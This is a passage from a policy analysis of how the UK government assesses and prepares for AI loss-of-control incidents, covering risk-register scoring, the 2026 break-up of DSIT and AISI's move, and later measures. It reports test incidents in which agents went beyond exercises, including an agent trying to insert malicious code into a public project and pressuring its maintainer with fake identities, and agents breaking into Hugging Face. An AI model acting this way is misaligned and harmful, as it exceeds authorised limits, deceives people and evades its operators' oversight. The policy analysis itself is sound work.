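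Until its abolition, DSIT would have been the obvious owner of the entry, since it had the AI risk register and AISI's expertise, but it could not have handled the consequences alone. The arrangement for severe storms is a better model than a single lead. AISI would assess the hazard, as the Met Office does for storms, the Cabinet Office would coordinate, and the health department and the Treasury would deal with hospitals and banks. Somebody would still have to own the entry between emergencies and keep the scenario up to date.

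The time horizon is harder to settle. If a person had ordered the agent to escape, the escape would be a cyber attack, assessed over two years. An escape that nobody ordered does not fit the government's description of a malicious risk, which refers to "malign actors who seek to do us harm", so it would probably count as an accident, assessed over five years. But the government uses the shorter period because threats change quickly, and that reason applies equally to AI.

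The choice could alter the score. If the incident had a constant 1.5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in two years would be 1 − 0.985², or about 3%, which scores 3 for likelihood. Over five years it would be 1 − 0.985⁵, or about 7%, which scores 4. Labelling the incident an "accident" would therefore move it up a band without any change in the danger. A constant rate is doubtful, because developers are making agents more capable and businesses are giving them more access.

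Officials could adapt the test of intent, capability and vulnerability that they use for malicious risks. For an AI agent, a tendency to act against its operators' aims would replace intent. Capability would mean the agent's ability to evade control, and vulnerability would mean weaknesses in monitoring and shutdown systems as well as in hospitals and banks. AISI already studies the first two. An assessor would still need evidence on all three from real use, since an agent may behave differently in a test.

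That evidence would probably not support a precise likelihood. After the break-ins by agents under test in 2026, the early steps are no longer speculative, but the break-ins are much weaker evidence of how often people would then fail to stop an agent. Expert opinion does not fill the gap. In a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026), dozens of current and former US officials saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI. A 10% chance would score 4, but only if the respondents had in mind this kind of incident and the same period. "Losing control of AI" could mean a few weeks of disruption or the permanent end of human government.

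If the disruption killed 150 people and cost £3 billion, its impact would score 3 for deaths and 4 for economic damage, before officials considered the other dimensions and combined the scores. That would put it near digital resilience failure on the chart. A global catastrophe could not score above 5, a level that begins at just over 1,000 deaths, and officials might judge it too unlikely to include in a reasonable worst case. An NRR entry could therefore help the country prepare for a severe incident from which it could recover, but it would be a poor guide to how much effort to put into preventing human extinction.

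### Whether the register should have one

Weak evidence is a reason to show wide uncertainty around loss of control, but it does not justify leaving the risk out. Critics could fairly object that a score would look more certain than it was. Departments use the chart to compare risks, and a dot based mostly on judgement might lead them to divert money from floods, for which they have decades of data. But the government already publishes a range for digital resilience failure that runs from 1% to over 25%, across three of the five likelihood bands.

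Existing plans are a better reason for caution, because officials prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. The 2026 register already has scenarios for a widespread digital failure and for attacks on data centres, and hospitals that plan for those will also be better prepared for a rogue agent. Adding an entry for every new cause would lengthen the register without necessarily making anyone safer.

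Common-consequence planning prepares responders for the damage better than for dealing with its cause. After the CrowdStrike outage, engineers could repair machines without the faulty update reacting, but an AI agent that was still active might break into the repaired systems again. Plans for cyber attacks allow for an opponent who adapts, but after a loss of control responders would also need to find every copy of the agent, get help from the developer, perhaps persuade foreign data centres to shut down servers, and decide when it was safe to reconnect. Emergency teams should know whom to contact before such an incident starts.

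A published entry would also let outsiders check the government's thinking. Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister responsible for the 2025 register, wrote in its foreword that openness allowed people to challenge the assessments. In April 2026, for example, Berry and three other MPs asked the responsible minister and two parliamentary committee chairs for the NRR to include risks from the UK's lack of digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it relies on (Berry, 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*). Nobody outside government can make an equally specific request about DSIT's loss-of-control scenarios without seeing them. Some details would have to stay secret, but the government already publishes entries on chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

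On balance, the case for including loss of control is stronger, though it need not be a separate risk. Under the method for the 2025 register, officials add another scenario to an existing risk if it would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. Flooding has three scenarios, for the coast, rivers and surface water. An agent that keeps acting after its operators try to stop it appears to meet the planning test, so officials could add it as a second scenario under digital resilience failure. This would reuse the existing work on consequences and make departments plan for containment. Officials would first have to agree on the definition that Narayan did not provide.

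## The abolition of DSIT and preparation for AI incidents, July to December 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT in his first week. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, divided most of the department's work among three others:

- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the adoption of AI across the public sector, and AISI.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website. It also took cyber security policy, according to SC Magazine UK's *How The UK’s Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*.
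- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took science and innovation.

Ministers argued that technology underlies every industry and public service, so technology policy belonged in the departments where it could have the most direct effect. They moved AI to the centre of government because they wanted the civil service to adopt it quickly. AISI moved as part of the same change, and the fact sheet gave no separate reason, such as national security.

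AI strategy went to a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which Burnham created to house his office and the core of the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Lord Vallance chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, who is now minister for AI and attends Cabinet, leads it. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant. The Taskforce's published remit was to transform public services and increase growth, with no mention of risk.

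The same announcement placed AISI in the OPMC, but the earlier fact sheet and AISI's GOV.UK page put it in the Cabinet Office. The difference may be only in wording, because the OPMC contains much of the Cabinet Office.

Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the changes divided experts. Dunlop, responding for the Institute for Government, a think tank, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake because DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, and had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. She warned that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She also noted that Narayan's responsibilities were split between two departments, neither of which contained the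 Government Digital Service or its team for building AI tools. She accepted that DSIT had struggled for influence at first, but thought Burnham should have given it more backing.

Dunlop's argument is most persuasive on AI adoption. The Government Digital Service was once part of the Cabinet Office and struggled to change other departments from there, so a central position does not guarantee results. Her article did not discuss national risk assessment, where the move had a clear advantage because AISI joined the department that runs the NSRA.

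The reorganisation separated AISI from cyber policy, which DSIT had also held. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that the move gave AISI more direct influence across government. But she asked whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated, given how closely AISI must work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

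### The register and the COBR Directorate

The government does not appear to have said publicly who now keeps DSIT's AI risk register. The fact sheet mentions neither the register nor the Central AI Risk Function, the DSIT team responsible for it. The Cabinet Office is the most likely holder because AI strategy moved there, but this is an inference. Officials could instead have divided the entries by subject, for example by giving disinformation to the digital department.

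In February Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, could refer an MP's question about loss of control to another department's register. If that register has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the officials who keep it now work in the same department as those who run the NSRA, which would make it easier to combine the two records, or at least compare them. There is no public sign that anyone has done so.

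It is just as unclear how AISI works with the COBR Directorate, the Cabinet Office's unit for preparation and crisis response. No public source seems to explain when AISI should alert the directorate to a dangerous finding, or whether AISI's staff would join a COBR meeting in an emergency. They may have private arrangements. Sharing a department makes such arrangements easier to agree but does not require them.

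DSIT's own emergency duties also had to move to other departments. Responsibility for telecommunications disruption presumably moved to the digital department along with telecoms policy. The fact sheet does not mention space-based services, on which DSIT had also led.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

On 28 July, six days after ministers announced AISI's move, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had been testing whether AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do.

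According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

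AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Mistakes in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treated the models' failure to respect limits as a further cause and said the institute had since done extensive work on test security and monitoring.

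These figures are little use for scoring likelihood. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort under unusual conditions. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was outside testing, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The incident is more useful as evidence that an agent can deceive people in pursuit of a task without being instructed to deceive them.

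OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the break-in on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether their voluntary safety commitments were still enough.

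Three days later, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's account in *Artificial intelligence update*. He wrote that all the incidents had happened in testing or development, and that existing security measures with comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He added that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards. So the controls that failed were mainly those of the companies and institutes running the agents, and an organisation could meet those standards and still be exposed. Narayan did not mention any duty to report an incident.

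### £115 million for two programmes

The same statement announced £115 million, within the Defence Investment Plan, for two new programmes. One is for AI biosecurity, which presumably means dealing with AI that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The other is to build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the programmes would share the money, which body would lead each, or when they would be ready.

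The second programme matters because most of the government's earlier work on frontier AI had been about understanding the models. A response team must instead take incident reports, work out whether an agent is still active, and contact the developer and the owners of the affected computers.

Most of the other measures in the statement were for ordinary cyber defence, including £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. The NCSC had also published advice in August on using AI agents securely. These would help against an agent as well as a human attacker, but they do not establish who would be in charge.

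### The October measures

In late September the government still described AI regulation largely as a job for existing regulators. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office on 28 September, said that these regulators regulated most AI systems "at the point of use". This approach does not fit the summer's incidents well, because those happened in tests, before any hospital or bank was using the agents. But ministers had not ruled out other approaches. Narayan (2026) had told a committee chair on 23 September that the full range of interventions was under consideration.

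Narayan used firmer language on 12 October, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to legislate "wherever necessary". On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out the measures, three of which concerned serious incidents.

The government had begun work with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise. Its announcement described the work as being "with" the two bodies, which leaves unclear who is leading it. It also did not explain how the planning relates to the previous month's incident response programme, though the two are probably connected.

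Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. AISI's own incident was one. Near misses are especially valuable for a risk with little history, because assessors would otherwise have to wait for a disaster to learn from. With enough reports, assessors could start to see which failures recur, but companies would need a common definition of a near miss and some confidence that they would not just be punished for reporting one.

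Finally, ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. The bill tightens cyber security requirements for essential services such as health, energy and water. It extends them to data centres and companies that manage IT for others, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The possible changes would help protect these services from AI risks, including loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

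That phrase is the closest thing to a public definition of loss of control since Narayan declined to give one in March. It covers an agent that escapes its operators, but does not clearly cover gradual dependence on AI, which DSIT had also included.

The bill is a convenient way to legislate because it is already before Parliament, but its main duties fall on the services that an agent might damage. If an agent escaped during a test at an AI company but did no damage, a water company's duty to report attacks would not reveal it. To catch such near misses, ministers would have to extend the duty to developers and testers, through this bill or another law. The timing is also uncertain. SC Magazine UK reported a warning from the law firm Pinsent Masons that the reorganisation could delay a programme already expected to run towards 2029.

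In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's approach, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. The lack of statutory access was a practical problem. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The October announcement said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. AISI may have regained access, but a company could withhold a model again.

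### AISI's letter and the Cabinet committee

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, who asked them to publish the letter the next day. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026). They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). If the trend continued, AI might eventually improve itself without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors thought this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

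Their central judgement was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, which they prefaced with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They were more definite about safety techniques, writing that there was no reliable evidence that current ones would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of their evidence came from AISI's tests of hacking ability. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. At a doubling time of five months, task length grows more than fivefold in a year, compared with almost threefold at eight months.

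These tests are good evidence that AI is becoming better at hacking. They are weaker evidence about whether oversight will fail, because that also depends on how quickly safety research and monitoring improve. The directors' uncertainty is therefore reasonable, and they did not give a probability for officials to enter in the NSRA.

They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. If they are right, the usual practice of waiting for better evidence before planning is poorly suited to this risk. The government could instead decide in advance what it would do if, for example, a company reported that AI was doing most of its research. Such a warning is hard to disprove, however, because a lack of clear evidence would also be expected if it were true, and this is a reason to decide beforehand which signs to watch for.

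Burnham quoted the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. Darren Jones had asked for something similar within the National Security Council in 2023, when he was in opposition. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the new committee a wider purpose, which is to gain the benefits of AI as well as manage it safely. The announcement did not list the committee's members or say whether it would oversee the AI risk register or consider the NSRA. The committee could give departments a place to settle disputes about AI risk, but ministers would still need officials to bring them an agreed assessment.

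Burnham also wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and misuse. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. This adds diplomacy to its testing and its new work on incident planning. The autumn Budget had provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not specify AISI's share.

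### Who is responsible in December 2026

In late November a cyber attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, giving the new arrangements an early test. Burnham said that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, asked the department for an expert-led review of the lessons for government, and asked the cabinet secretary to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

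Ministers also promised an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would commit them only to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. As the bill stood, hospitals and energy companies faced stricter duties than the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

Responsibilities at the start of December were as follows.

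| Task | Who does it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | AISI, within the Cabinet Office | AISI has no legal right to test a model and cannot stop its release |
| AI policy | The minister for AI and the AI Taskforce, with existing regulators for each sector | No public source names the keeper of the AI risk register |
| Cyber defence | The NCSC gives technical advice, the digital department makes policy, and organisations protect their own systems | The bill's new duties do not cover government services |
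| National risk assessment | The Cabinet Office runs the NSRA, and lead departments assess their own risks | No department is publicly named as the owner of loss of control |
| Crisis response | The COBR Directorate coordinates, and lead departments manage emergencies in their sectors | No public source names a lead for an incident caused by an AI agent, or for the new response programme |

The last gap is the most urgent. The usual fallback is for the Cabinet Office to coordinate until the prime minister chooses a lead. This is workable in a slow crisis, but the Cabinet Office's own warning about speed is a good argument for choosing the lead before an AI agent starts spreading.

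AISI would be an obvious source of expertise in such an emergency, but its own tests could also cause one. After the July incident it investigated itself, published the results and said it intended to work with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, on a voluntary outside review. If a later test did serious damage, somebody other than AISI would need to lead both the response and the inquiry, and ministers have not said who.
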